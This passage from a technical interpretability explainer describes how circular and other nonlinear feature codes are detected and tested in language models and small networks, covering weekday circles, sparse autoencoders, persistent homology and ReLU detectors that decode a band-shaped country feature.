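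Some codes remain nonlinear after any such division. Another entrant trained a model to place positive-sentiment sentences on a circle and the others at its centre, with the angle independent of every label. Dividing the sentences by food, country or any other feature leaves a full circle around the centre in both groups, so relabelling doesn't help and the analyst has to describe the shape itself.

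## Telling a circle from clusters, arcs and other curves

Researchers call a code circular in two senses. In the entrant's model with positive sentiment on a circle, the network decodes a yes/no feature from a point's distance to the centre, and the angle carries no information about it. In language models, "circular" more often describes the code for a quantity that repeats, such as the day of the week, where the angle gives the day and the radius is mostly irrelevant.

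Training one classifier on the radius and another on the angle distinguishes the two cases, as it did for country in the puzzle. Only the radius classifier should predict a yes/no feature encoded in the radius, and only the angle classifier should predict a weekday encoded in the angle.

### Regression onto the cosine and sine

If we number the days from 0 to 6 and fit a regression to predict the number, Monday (0) and Sunday (6) count as far apart, although they are neighbours. Instead, we give day α the angle θ = 2πα/7 and fit two linear regressions from the activation vector, one for cos θ and one for sin θ. The two predictions are the coordinates of a point in a plane, and the angle of that point gives the predicted day. A cyclic quantity like this is therefore linearly encoded, using two directions instead of one, whereas country at layer L is not.

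A linear map can fit the days to a circle well even if they don't lie on one. Suppose the model gives each day its own cluster, with all seven clusters equally far apart. Their centres span six dimensions, so a linear map can send them to any seven points in a plane, including the corners of a heptagon in calendar order. Testing on new sentences won't reveal the problem, because they mention the same seven days.

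Changing the order of the days distinguishes a circle from seven equidistant clusters. Seven days can be arranged around a circle in 360 ways, ignoring rotations and mirror images. The calendar order fits best if the days lie on a circle, but all 360 orders fit equally well if they form equidistant clusters.

The mean activation vectors m₀, ..., m₆ of the seven days also allow a direct measurement. We can write them as a sum of waves that go round the week once, twice or three times:

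Fₖ = Σ m_α e^(−2πikα/7), share of wave k = |Fₖ|² / (|F₁|² + |F₂|² + |F₃|²)

The once-a-week wave has a share of 1 on a perfect circle and 1/3 for seven equidistant clusters. For twelve equidistant months, the once-a-year wave has a share of only 2/11. A straight line from Monday to Sunday gives 0.66, so an intermediate value is ambiguous.

### Searching for circles with sparse autoencoders

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for circles without choosing a concept in advance. They used sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild each activation vector h as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set:

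h ≈ D · ReLU(Eh)

The columns of D are the directions, and the ReLU outputs determine how much of each to use. Training minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the number of nonzero outputs. Each output and its direction together make up one feature of the autoencoder.

Two directions are enough to span the plane of a circle, but most points on the circle would then need both. If more are available, the autoencoder can spread them around the circle and use only the few nearest to each point. Engels and colleagues saw this when they trained autoencoders with two and ten features on a synthetic circle. Neighbouring directions are similar, which suggests a way to search:

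1. Link every pair of directions whose cosine similarity exceeds a threshold, and treat each connected set as a group. Spectral clustering, a standard grouping method, is an alternative.
2. Rebuild the activation vectors using one group at a time, leaving out inputs that activate none of its features.
3. Plot the principal components of the result, or test them automatically for structure that doesn't split into simpler features.

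In GPT-2-small, an early OpenAI language model, the search found circles for days of the week, months and years of the twentieth century. In Mistral 7B, a larger model, it found circles for days and months. The circles usually appeared in the second and third principal components. The first component measured intensity and set the circle's radius, so the arrangement was closer to a cone.

### Testing whether a plane splits into simpler features

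A two-dimensional plot may show two ordinary features that happen to share a plane. Engels and colleagues call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into parts a and b that meet either of two conditions:

- **Separable:** a and b are statistically independent. Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- **Mixture:** a and b are never active together, and one of them occupies fewer dimensions than the whole. A set of dog breeds with one direction each might be an example.

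Real activations rarely meet these conditions exactly, so the researchers measure how close they come. The separability index is the lowest mutual information found between the two coordinates over 1,000 rotations. Mutual information measures how much knowing one coordinate helps predict the other, so a value near zero means the plane splits into two nearly independent coordinates. The mixture index is the largest share of points that lie close to any one straight line, where "close" means within a tenth of the points' root-mean-square distance from that line. A high value means the plane probably contains a lower-dimensional feature.

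Four equally common clusters at the corners of a square have a separability index of zero, because they are two independent yes/no features. The index is above zero for an even circle, because no rotation makes its coordinates independent. The mixture index is less helpful for telling a continuous circle from clusters arranged around one, because the two can have similar values. It is about 0.22 for an even circle and 2/7 (about 0.29) for seven tight clusters at the corners of a heptagon, since a line can pass through two of them.

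Engels and colleagues ranked 1,000 groups in GPT-2 by multiplying the separability index by one minus the mixture index, and the day, month and year circles came 9th, 28th and 15th. When they ranked each group by the worse of its ranks on the two indices instead, the months fell to 105th. The tests can shorten a list of candidates, but someone still has to look at the plots. The researchers do not know why they found so few other interpretable examples. Their search may have missed some, or there may not be many.

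### Editing the weekday in Mistral and Llama

The researchers then looked for tasks that might use the circles. They gave the models prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is", covering every combination of starting day or month and duration, up to seven days or twelve months.

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
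| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Random guessing, on average | 7 | 12 |

In Mistral and Llama, the activation vectors at the starting day or month form a circle in the top two principal components at many layers. This is better evidence of shape than a cosine and sine fit, because principal component analysis doesn't use the labels.

To test whether the models use the circle, Engels and colleagues fitted the cosine and sine regression to the top five principal components. They moved the activation to another day's position on the circle and set everything outside the plane to its average over the prompts, in case the model also encoded the day elsewhere. They then measured how far the edit shifted the output from the original answer towards the new day's answer.

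In early layers, editing the circle worked almost as well as replacing the whole activation vector with one from a prompt about the new day. It usually worked better than replacing the five components. The effect disappeared around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last word of the prompt.

Editing the circle from the autoencoder search also worked. At layer 8 of Mistral, it changed the logit difference to −2.01, compared with −2.58 for a circle fitted to the weekday prompts (more negative is better). When the researchers used the same two circles at layer 6, the logit difference was −2.32 with the autoencoder's circle and 0.029 with the fitted one, so the autoencoder's plane seems less specific to one layer.

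They also moved the activation to a grid of positions inside and outside the circle at layer 5 of Mistral. The predicted day depended mainly on the angle. This shows how the model reads the plane, but not that it treats the day as continuous, because seven output directions, each favouring one day, would also divide the plane into wedges.

There is no such test for GPT-2. It gets only 8 of 49 weekday arithmetic problems right, so it has no working weekday arithmetic for an edit to change. Its circles show that the information is arranged in a circle, but we don't know whether the model uses that arrangement.

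### Looking between the days

The days in these plots form seven clusters with gaps between them. To test whether points could fall in the gaps, Engels and colleagues gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". At layer 30, the "very late" points moved towards the next day and the "very early" points towards the previous one.

This favours a continuous code over seven unrelated labels, but the model could instead be blending two neighbouring clusters. A blend lies on the straight line between the two clusters, and on a heptagon the midpoint of that line is only 10 per cent closer to the centre than the circle is. The plots would need to be very precise to show the difference. The evidence also comes from a much later layer than the successful edits.

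Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, intervened on Llama 3.1 8B by moving activations gradually from the average "Wednesday" to the average "Thursday", and the probabilities of the output words changed smoothly. We should expect a smooth change even with two separate clusters, because the output probabilities are a smooth function of the activation. A stronger test would check whether the halfway point behaves like a time between the two days, for example in a question about hours.

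### Fitting several candidate shapes

A circle may fit well only because nobody tried an arc. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, fit several shapes and compare them. The analyst scales the labels to run from 0 to 1 and states each shape as a rule for the distance between two labels. With δ as the difference between the labels, their candidates include:

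| Shape | Ideal distance |
|---|---|
| Line | δ |
| Semicircle | 2 sin(πδ/2) |
| Circle | 2 sin(π × the smaller of δ and 1 − δ) |
| Logarithmic line | difference between the labels' logarithms |
| Clusters | 0 for equal labels, 1 otherwise |

For each shape, the method finds a linear projection W that makes distances between the projected points match the ideal distances d as closely as possible. It then calculates the stress on points that it did not use for fitting:

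stress = Σ (‖Whᵢ − Whⱼ‖ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ²

The sums run over all pairs of points, and lower stress means a better fit. The ideal distances differ most between shapes for labels near opposite ends of the range. For 1 January and 31 December, the ideal distance is close to 0 on a circle, 1 on a line and 2 on a semicircle. Telling a circle from an arc therefore requires plenty of points near both ends. Engels and colleagues describe the years of the twentieth century as circular, while Tiblias and colleagues call the same structure U-shaped. An open curve seems more natural, since 1999 has no special connection to 1900.

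Tiblias and colleagues gave language models short stories in which three people did something on different dates. When the question asked who did it first, a circle best fitted the activations for the dates. When the question asked who did it in a particular season, the activations for the same dates formed clusters at the end of the prompt. A researcher who claims to have found a circle therefore has to specify the prompt, the layer and the word at which they recorded the activations.

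As a control, the researchers fitted a linear shape to both real and shuffled labels in three models on a task about durations. The stress was between 0.07 and 0.11 with real labels and about 0.6 with shuffled ones, so the method can't fit a line to arbitrary labels. This control doesn't help us choose between a line and a circle, because shuffling destroys both.

The scores for different shapes were often close. Repeated cross-validation left ties, which the researchers broke by resampling the data 500 times and testing the average ranks. Resampling adds no new data, but with enough repetitions a tiny, consistent difference becomes statistically significant, so the size of the difference in stress is more informative than the ranking.

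The number of dimensions also affects the comparison between a circle and clusters. The main analysis used three dimensions, which allow at most four equidistant clusters, while seven need six dimensions. A circle could therefore score better in three dimensions just because seven equidistant clusters are impossible there. Tiblias and colleagues report similar results with more dimensions, but anyone applying the method to weekdays or months should also repeat the analysis with more dimensions.

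The model does use the fitted subspaces. Adding noise to as few as two of their dimensions in the first layer reduced accuracy, while adding it to random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. However, this test doesn't identify the shape within the fitted subspaces.

### Persistent homology

Persistent homology tests for a loop without using labels or assuming that the loop is round. We choose a distance ε, connect every pair of points at most ε apart, and fill in the triangle between any three points that are all connected to each other. As ε grows from zero, a ring of points first joins into a closed loop, and later the triangles cover the hole in the middle. We record the values of ε at which each loop appears and disappears. A loop that survives over a wide range of ε is more likely to be real than one that disappears almost at once.

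For tight clusters spaced evenly around a circle of radius 1, we can calculate both values:

| Arrangement | Loop appears at | Loop disappears at |
|---|---|---|
| 4 clusters | 1.41 | 2.00 |
| 7 clusters | 0.87 | 1.95 |
| 12 clusters | 0.52 | 1.73 |
| Very many points | close to 0 | 1.73 |

Four clusters at the corners of a square also produce a loop, although they may represent only two yes/no features. The loop appears at a smaller ε for a well-filled circle. Seven clusters that are all equally far apart produce no loop, because every connection forms at the same ε and the triangles fill in immediately. A semicircle also produces no loop if its points are close together.

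The method needs enough points to close the gaps. If we scatter 20 points at random around the circle, the loop typically appears at about 1.07, because the largest gap is that wide. With 100 points, it appears at about 0.32. But more points require much more computation, since 1,000 points can form 166 million triangles.

Noise is a bigger problem in high dimensions. Mistral 7B's activation vectors have 4,096 dimensions. If every dimension adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to a circle of radius 1, the noise alone puts any two points about 1.8 apart. The loop survives over a much narrower range relative to its size. Projecting the data onto a few dimensions first helps, but if the analyst used weekday labels to choose them, the projection may have created the loop. The test should then use days that were not used to choose the plane, or compare the loop with those from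 planes fitted to other orders of the days.

Stray points can also hide a real loop. A single point at the centre connects to the whole circle at ε = 1, so the loop disappears at that scale instead of at 1.73. The cone in GPT-2 could cause this, because inputs that activate the feature weakly lie near the cone's tip and fill the hole. Dividing each point by its intensity turns the cone back into a circle. If a loop survives, we still have to colour the points by day to see whether the days follow the right order around it.

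### Circles from words that occur together

A network can produce a circle of months without calculating anything with dates. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a simple autoencoder on Wikipedia text. Each input was a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that recorded which common words occurred in a passage, and the network had to compress the list into fewer numbers and restore it. When the compressed list had 1,000 numbers, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order.

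The circle comes from the text, where January occurs near February and December more often than near August. If the correlation between two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, the principal components of the twelve months are waves around the year, apart from a constant part that all months share. If neighbouring months have the strongest correlations, the wave with one cycle has the most variance. Its cosine and sine parts give each month a position on a circle. Prieto and colleagues found the same circle by running principal component analysis on the lists of words themselves, without a network.

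Compression makes the network keep this arrangement. When there are too few dimensions to give each word its own perpendicular direction, the directions have to overlap, and overlap between words that occur together can help. For instance, "December" is evidence for "Christmas", so giving the two similar directions improves the reconstruction. In a simulation with twelve features and cyclic correlations, networks with fewer than six hidden dimensions arranged the features in a circle. Networks with six to ten arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions, and with twelve, each feature had its own perpendicular direction.

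Prieto and colleagues call features of this kind presence-coding, because each one detects whether something is there. They contrast these with value-coding features, which represent numbers such as a coordinate or the cosine of an angle. Networks trained on modular addition develop circles even though their training inputs have no useful correlations. The accuracy of one such network was 94 per cent when the researchers kept only the sine and cosine directions, and 3 per cent when they removed only those directions.

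Prieto and colleagues propose telling the two accounts apart by checking whether the geometry reflects which features occur together. This is difficult for months and weekdays. Months that occur together in text are also close in the calendar, so we would expect the same order under either account. The definitions also overlap. A straight line can separate each corner of a heptagon from the others, so a linear classifier can detect every day, and linear regressions can also recover the cosine and sine.

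Some other evidence would help more:

- **Spacing.** Saturday and Sunday presumably occur together more often than Tuesday and Wednesday. If correlations produced the circle, the weekend days should be closer together. Equal steps would be more useful for arithmetic.
- **Circles without the skill.** GPT-2's circles fit the correlation account well, because the model answers weekday and month questions no better than chance.
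- **Interventions.** The edits in Mistral and Llama show that these models use the plane to work out an answer. They say nothing about where the circle came from, and a model could easily learn to calculate with an arrangement that correlations had already produced.

We can't rule out either account for large language models. The correlation account is a good reason not to treat a circle as evidence of clock arithmetic unless an intervention supports that interpretation.

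### Curves that look like circles or lines

A curve can also have more bends than a two-dimensional plot shows. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic language model, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains. A linear probe predicts this count with an R² of 0.985, so it accounts for 98.5 per cent of the variance. That result alone would suggest that the model stores the count along a line.

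The researchers averaged the activation vectors for each count from 1 to 150 and found that six principal components accounted for 95 per cent of the variance between the averages. The counts form a twisting curve that looks like a helix in the first three components and bends in a more complicated way in the next three. Linear regression works because the curve's position along some direction increases fairly steadily with the count, although the curve also moves in other directions.

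Ten autoencoder features cover the curve. Each responds to a range of counts, such as 35 to 55, and usually two are active at once. The ranges widen as the count rises.

The extra dimensions let the model place counts on a curve, which keeps neighbouring counts distinct without making any vector very long. On a straight line, 150 positions would have to be either very close together or very far from the origin. The model can also rotate a curve, which it can't do with a line. Gurnee and colleagues found an attention head that rotates the curve for the current count so that it lines up, with a slight offset, with the curve for the line width. The match is strongest just before the line of text is full.

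They explain the ripples with a simple example. Suppose we want 150 points around a circle, each similar to its neighbours and perpendicular to the rest. This is easy in 150 dimensions. If we squeeze the points into five dimensions while preserving their similarities as well as possible, the curve ripples, and points further away from any given point become alternately dissimilar and similar to it. In three dimensions, such a curve resembles the seam of a baseball. They point out that dates of the year and colours had this shape in earlier measurements, so a plot of dates that looks like a plain circle may be a flattened view of a rippled loop. When described with the waves from the weekday example, a rippled loop has a substantial share in waves with more than one cycle.

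The model uses this curve. Removing the six-dimensional subspace increased the prediction error mainly where the next token was a line break. Replacing the average vector for the true count with the one for another count changed whether the model broke the line.

### How sparse autoencoders break up curves

In the line-breaking study, the features followed the curve neatly. Bhalla and colleagues found a less tidy picture when they trained five kinds of sparse autoencoder on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. They distinguish three outcomes:

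- **Capture:** a small, fixed group of features is active everywhere on the curve. The group is no larger than the number of dimensions the curve needs.
- **Shattering:** separate features cover separate parts of the curve and are rarely active together.
- **Dilution:** many features with overlapping ranges cover the curve, and no small group reconstructs it.

Autoencoders captured synthetic circles, spheres, helices and other shapes best when limited to about four features at once. In Llama, the autoencoders mostly diluted the curves across many features. In the curve for calendar years, for instance, many features responded to the last digit and others to the decade, so no single feature revealed the overall shape.

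These results show a weakness in the search by Engels and colleagues, which groups features by how similar their directions are. The search works if the directions are closely packed around a circle. Ten evenly spaced directions are 36° apart, so neighbours have a cosine similarity of 0.81. With only four, neighbours are 90° apart and have a similarity of 0, so the search would treat them as unrelated.

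Bhalla and colleagues compared five ways to group features for colours, days and temperature. Similarity of direction failed to recover the groups. The two best methods used how often features were active together and a statistical model that estimates how each pair of features affect one another after accounting for all the others. The model can also group features that are almost never active together, which is what shattering produces. The comparison is a fairly small test, with only three features per concept, but it gives one possible reason why the earlier search found so few circles.

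Some autoencoder features are less fragmented than this. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained autoencoders of increasing size on two text-embedding models. About 70 per cent of the features in a dictionary of roughly 4,000 had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 features. Some broad features that split into narrower ones also reappeared at larger sizes. Their theory assumes that each concept has a single direction, so it may describe those stable features well but not weekdays or years.

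### A checklist for "this is a circle"

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, grade claims about features by the evidence behind them, with a successful probe near the bottom of the scale and an intervention that changes behaviour near the top. A claim about a circle needs both kinds of evidence, plus some checks on its shape:

1. Say whether the feature is in the radius or the angle, and give the layer, the token position and the type of prompt.
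2. Plot the average activation for each label in more than two components, and report how much of the variance the once-round wave explains.
3. Compare the natural order of the labels with other orders, using the same regression.
4. Measure the gap between the last label and the first. If it is much wider than the others, the shape is an arc.
5. Fit a line, an arc and clusters to the same data, with enough dimensions for each, and compare the stress on held-out points.
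6. If you use persistent homology, correct for intensity first and report when the loop appears as well as when it disappears.
7. Test values between the labels before calling the circle continuous.
8. Check which labels occur together in the training text, and whether the spacing on the circle follows the same pattern.
9. Move the activation to a new angle and check that the output changes to the answer for that angle. If the model can't do any task that depends on the quantity, as with GPT-2 and weekdays, claim only that the arrangement is circular.

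## How ReLU layers create and undo the nonlinear code

The network encodes country linearly at h1, nonlinearly at layer L and linearly again at h3. It is small enough that an analyst can follow both changes unit by unit and see what each ReLU does.

### How the linear copy disappears

Layer L first computes 64 weighted sums of the h1 activations, a = Wh₁ + b, and then applies the ReLU. The entrant who trained the bottleneck probe also ran linear probes on these sums before the ReLU. Country was still easy to read, but almost all of the signal came from units that the ReLU was about to silence:

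| Units, before the ReLU | Linear accuracy for country |
|---|---|
| 53 units that are negative for nearly every sentence | 0.981 |
| The other 11 units | 0.476 |

The four-point example can show the same effect with a layer of two units. The first unit computes x + 4, where x is the position on the shared food and country axis. The second computes C − 2, where C is +1 for sentences with a country and −1 for the rest.

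| Food | Country | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | (1, −3) | (1, 0) |
| no | yes | (3, −1) | (3, 0) |
| yes | yes | (5, −1) | (5, 0) |
| yes | no | (7, −3) | (7, 0) |

Before the ReLU, a threshold of −2 on the second unit perfectly separates the country sentences from the rest. After the ReLU, that unit outputs zero for every sentence, and only the band on the first unit is left.

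Country is linearly encoded at h1, so 53 arbitrary weighted sums of the h1 activations would probably preserve most of what a linear probe can find there. The 53 silenced units therefore need not be a special store for country. The result for the 11 active units is more surprising, because they are also weighted sums of h1, yet a linear probe on them does no better than guessing.

You can confirm this from the weights without a probe. Let μ₁ and μ₀ be the mean h1 vectors of the sentences with and without a country, and let wᵢ be the weights of unit i. The two class means of that unit's sum then differ by wᵢ·(μ₁ − μ₀). If the two means are equal in each active unit, this product is close to zero for all 11. It should clearly differ from zero for at least some of the other 53 units.

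### Where the nonlinear copy comes from

The ReLU at layer L did not create the radial code. The entrant classified sentences by their distance from the centre of the bottleneck plane with an accuracy of 0.931 before the ReLU and 0.948 after it. The small difference may come from the 53 units, because the probe's barely trained weights on them add unrelated variation to the coordinates before the ReLU.

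The code must exist at h1 too, because no ReLU lies between h1 and the sums a. If Q holds the two perpendicular axes of the plane, the coordinates before the ReLU are

Qᵀa = (QᵀW)h₁ + Qᵀb

These are weighted sums of the h1 activations plus two constants, so some two-dimensional projection of h1 shows the same arrangement of sentences, alongside the linear copy.

A weighted sum can move, stretch or flatten an arrangement of points, but it can't create an interaction between two features. If mentioning a country shifted the h1 vector by the same amount in the same direction whether or not the sentence mentioned a food, the means of the four groups would form a parallelogram. Every weighted sum would turn it into another parallelogram, possibly a flat one, with the two shifts still equal. On the toy axis, however, the shift reverses when the sentence mentions a food, so an earlier nonlinear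 step must have created the interaction.

Two ReLU units are enough for that step. If F is the same kind of label for food as C is for country, their product is

FC = ReLU(F + C) + ReLU(−F − C) − 1

If the features agree, one of the units outputs 2 and the product FC is 1. If they disagree, both units output 0 and FC is −1. The next layer can form x = 2F − FC as a weighted sum. So a network that starts with food and country as ordinary directions can build a band in a single hidden layer.

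The entrants' measurements don't show whether the puzzle network builds its code this way, or whether the code forms at h1, at h0 or partly inside MiniLM. To find out, an analyst could fit a linear regression from each earlier layer to the two plane coordinates, then check whether distances between the predicted coordinates still separate the country sentences. A close fit alone would be a poor guide, because in the toy example a regression that captured only food would explain most of the variance of x but contain no information about country.

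### How the next layer reads distance

The entrant found that the 16 units of h3 that matter most for the country output all work in much the same way. Each unit divides the plane with a line, and its output is zero on one side and grows with distance from the line on the other. The active sides face outward in different directions around the centre, so a point that moves far enough out in any direction activates some of the units.

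We can find each line from the weights. Let w and b be the weights and constant of one h3 unit, z = Qᵀh the position in the plane and h⊥ the part of the activation vector outside the plane. The unit's sum before its ReLU is

w·h + b = (Qᵀw)·z + (w·h⊥ + b)

If the second bracket hardly varies between sentences, the unit switches on at a fixed line perpendicular to Qᵀw. If it varies with another feature, such as whether the sentence is a question, the line shifts with that feature.

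The method is easiest to see on a single axis, where two opposed units recover the absolute value exactly:

|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

| x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x) | Sum | Country score, 2 − sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 (no country) | 0 | 3 | 3 | −1 |
| −1 (country) | 0 | 1 | 1 | +1 |
| +1 (country) | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| +3 (no country) | 3 | 0 | 3 | −1 |

The final score is a weighted sum of the two unit outputs, so country is linearly encoded again. This readout works whether or not the sentence mentions a food. If we plot the two outputs against each other, the four points lie on two lines that meet at a right angle, with the country sentences near the corner.

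In a plane, the network needs detectors that face in more directions. Take n of them with weight vectors of length 1, evenly spaced in angle, and let all their lines pass through the centre. For a point at distance r and angle θ, the detector facing angle φₖ outputs r cos(θ − φₖ) if the two angles are less than 90° apart, and zero otherwise. The positive part of the cosine averages 1/π over a full circle, so

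Σ ReLU(r cos(θ − φₖ)) ≈ (n/π) r

With 16 detectors, the sum is between 5.03r and 5.13r depending on the angle, close to the predicted 5.09r. With four detectors, it ranges from r to 1.41r, and the points with equal sums form a diamond instead of a circle. When n is even, the detectors come in opposite pairs, and the outputs of each pair add up to the absolute value of the position along one axis.

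The lines don't have to pass through the centre. If each one lies a distance t from it, every detector is silent inside radius t, and further out the sum is roughly

(n/π) (√(r² − t²) − t arccos(t/r))

With 16 detectors and t = 1, the sum is 0 for inner sentences at distance 1 and about 8.1 for outer sentences at distance 3. Small movements near the centre therefore don't change the country score.

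The detectors in the puzzle network are spread unevenly, and the entrant attributes the elliptical boundary to the sum growing faster in some directions than in others. For example, 2|u| + |v| reaches any given threshold twice as far out along the v axis as along the u axis.

Sixteen detectors are more than the geometry requires. Three lines can enclose a region in a plane, and two opposed units would be enough for clusters that form a perfect band along the food axis. The extra units may improve the fit or duplicate each other. The entrant's description also doesn't establish how much of the country output these 16 units produce together. Silencing the other units in h3 and measuring the accuracy for country would answer that.

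### The same readout in an image classifier

Two opposed groups of detectors also explain the image classifier with band-shaped labels. In *Takeaways from the Mechanistic Interpretability Challenges*, Casper describes training a small network on pictures of handwritten digits using a secret labelling rule, then challenging others to recover the rule from the network. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the challenge.

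The rule classifies each picture by its L1 distance from one fixed picture of a 1. This distance is the sum of the absolute differences between corresponding pixels. Pictures with a small or large distance belong to class 1, and those with a medium distance belong to class 0.

Heimersheim and Hobbhahn described the rule differently, as a band on a similarity score. To calculate the score, they subtracted ½ from each pixel t of the fixed picture, multiplied the result by the matching pixel p of the new picture, and added up the products. The two descriptions are nearly equivalent. If t is always 0 or 1 and p lies between them, then

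|p − t| = t − 2p(t − ½)

The distance, summed over all pixels, is a constant minus twice the score. Real digits have some grey pixels, so the match is approximate. The band reproduced 96.2 per cent of the network's answers, and the network was right on about 95.6 per cent of test pictures.

The two solvers started with the 200 units just before the output. Two principal components captured about 90 per cent of the variance, and the pictures plotted on them formed a V with class 0 at the corner, which is the shape two opposed detectors produce. To see what each arm represented, the solvers generated the input that most strongly activated each unit. The units for one arm responded to a 1, and those for the other responded to a 1 with light and dark swapped. The solvers counted 48 units of the first kind, 31 of the second and 121 that did nothing useful.

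Both groups push the output towards class 1, and no important unit pushes towards class 0. The network therefore treats class 0 as the default, which it chooses when neither group responds strongly. If s is the similarity score, an idealised version of the two groups is

ReLU(s + 7,762) + ReLU(−17,305 − s)

This sum is zero throughout the band for class 0 and grows on either side of it.

#### How the solvers confirmed it

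The solvers first set one group of units to zero, which gave a misleading result. The inverse detectors lower the score for class 1 when they detect nothing. Setting them to zero removed this contribution as well, which moved almost every picture into class 1. They then replaced each unit's activation with its lowest value in the dataset, which represents "nothing detected" better than zero does.

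With this change, the two groups behaved as predicted. Removing the inverse detectors reduced performance to chance on pictures that resemble the inverse, while removing the other group had almost no effect on them. The effects were reversed for pictures that resemble the 1.

They also used causal scrubbing, which replaces activations with others that should be interchangeable if the explanation is correct. They replaced each useless unit's activation with its activation on a random picture. If a detector should have been inactive, they used its activation on another picture for which it should also be inactive. If it should have been active, they used its activation on a picture with a similar score. When they made all the replacements at once, 93 to 94 per cent of the network's answers stayed the same, as long as the scores were within about 1 per cent of each other.

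This is better evidence for the mechanism than the recovered rule is. Casper had published the fixed picture as a hint, but he later regretted it because one person found the rule just by playing with the model. He confirmed both the rule and the two groups of detectors, and said the causal scrubbing result was the most compelling part of the solution.

For his second challenge, Casper trained a one-layer transformer to sort pairs of numbers into two classes defined by a rule that combined several arbitrary conditions. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn explained how the model computed its answers but argued that recovering the rule from it was impractical. Casper concluded that the network had learned to interpolate between nearby training examples instead of finding a coherent procedure. So we shouldn't expect every nonlinear label to come with a pair of clean detector groups.

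### When to expect a nonlinear code

A linear output requires a feature to be linear only in the last hidden layer. In earlier layers, the feature can take any form that the remaining layers can decode.

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, tested how much freedom this gives a network. They trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, where the model receives two numbers and gives one of 97 possible answers. They replaced the usual linear output with a small nonlinear network, and trained a linear probe on the same hidden states without letting the probe's training affect the model.

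The nonlinear output reached about 95 per cent accuracy on validation data, and the linear probe reached about 20 per cent. Guessing would give about 1 per cent, so the hidden states contained some linear information, but far less than the nonlinear output could use. The number embeddings in this model did not form the circle that training on modular arithmetic often produces. When the researchers retrained the model with other random seeds, some runs developed a circle, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs.

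The experiment shows that a network with a nonlinear output can use a nonlinear code but doesn't have to. It is weaker evidence for the researchers' broader claim that linear outputs explain why linear methods work so well in transformers. Their theorem covers only features that a linear map can recover, so much of its conclusion follows from that definition. A linear output also doesn't require a circle, because each of the 97 answers could have its own direction. The researchers accept that features used in nonlinear steps, such as computing a transformer's attention pattern, may not follow their rule.

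Layer L is in much the same position as the hidden states in that experiment, because the layers after it form a small nonlinear output network. The architecture allows country to be encoded either linearly or nonlinearly at layer L, and the other seven features are linear there.

Saving space is a poor explanation for why this network encodes country nonlinearly, although one entrant suggested that the network puts two features on one axis for that reason. A shortage of space can encourage such sharing, but the 11 active units here could give all eight features separate directions. The nonlinear code also makes the next layer's computation more complex, because h3 needs several detectors to recover a feature that h1 already encoded linearly.

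#### Was the code trained in deliberately?

The entrant who traced the units suspected that BlueDot used adversarial training to make country hard for a linear probe to read at layer L. In this kind of training, a linear probe learns to predict country from the layer, while the network learns to make the probe fail and still classify country correctly. This remains a conjecture, because BlueDot does not explain on its puzzle page how the nonlinear code arose.

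Three observations fit the conjecture. An adversary that receives only the outputs of layer L has no access to negative sums, so the network could keep a linear copy of country in units that the ReLU silences. The adversary would also explain why the class means are equal in every active unit, which is unlikely to happen by chance in 11 units at once. Finally, the feature goes from linear to nonlinear and back, although the task only requires it to be linear at the end.

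Retraining gives some further support. The entrant who built the sphere and helix codes first trained two networks of nearly the same design on the labels alone, with three units of layer L constrained to lie on one of the shapes. In both networks, linear probes for country at that layer had an AUC above 0.999. Ordinary training therefore tends to leave country linear there, although two modified networks are a small sample.

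These results suggest some pressure against linear readability, but they don't show that it came from adversarial training. A direct penalty on the difference between the class means could produce the same pattern. Training the original design many times, with and without each kind of pressure, would show which methods reproduce the band, the two dimensions and the 53 silent units together.

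## Confirming that the network uses the shape

A probe can recover any information in layer L, including information that later layers don't use. The next layer multiplies the activation vector h by its weight matrix W. If Wv = 0 for some direction v, then W(h + v) = Wh, so moving a sentence's activation vector along v doesn't change the output. A perfect disc inside a ring could lie entirely in such directions. One entrant's early attempts to build a shape produced a network that didn't use the shape.

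The puzzle network has a milder example. A probe can read food and sentiment from the bottleneck plane, but the network hardly needs the plane for either feature. When the entrant erased every sentence's position in that plane, accuracy on the features other than country fell by at most about two percentage points.

The gradient plane and the detectors in h3 connect the plane to the country output more directly. However, a gradient only describes the response to a very small change. Moving a sentence from the outer group to the inner one crosses lines where ReLU units switch on or off, so the analyst has to make the full move and run the rest of the network.

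### Moving sentences around the plane

As before, z = Qᵀh is a sentence's position in the plane. To move it to a new position z′ while keeping the other 62 dimensions fixed, we compute

h′ = h + Q(z′ − z)

and pass h′ to the later layers. The entrant who trained the bottleneck probe used three edits of this kind:

| Edit | New position | Effect on country | Effect on the other seven outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
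| Sweep | Points across the whole plane | "Country" inside an ellipse around the centre, "no country" outside it | Not reported |
| Radial move | Same direction from the centre, different distance | Inward moves flipped 82.1% of non-country sentences; outward moves flipped 99.2% of country sentences | Predictions changed in 0.6 to 1.2% of cases |
| Mean ablation | The same average position for every sentence | Accuracy fell to 0.501 | Accuracy fell by at most about two points |

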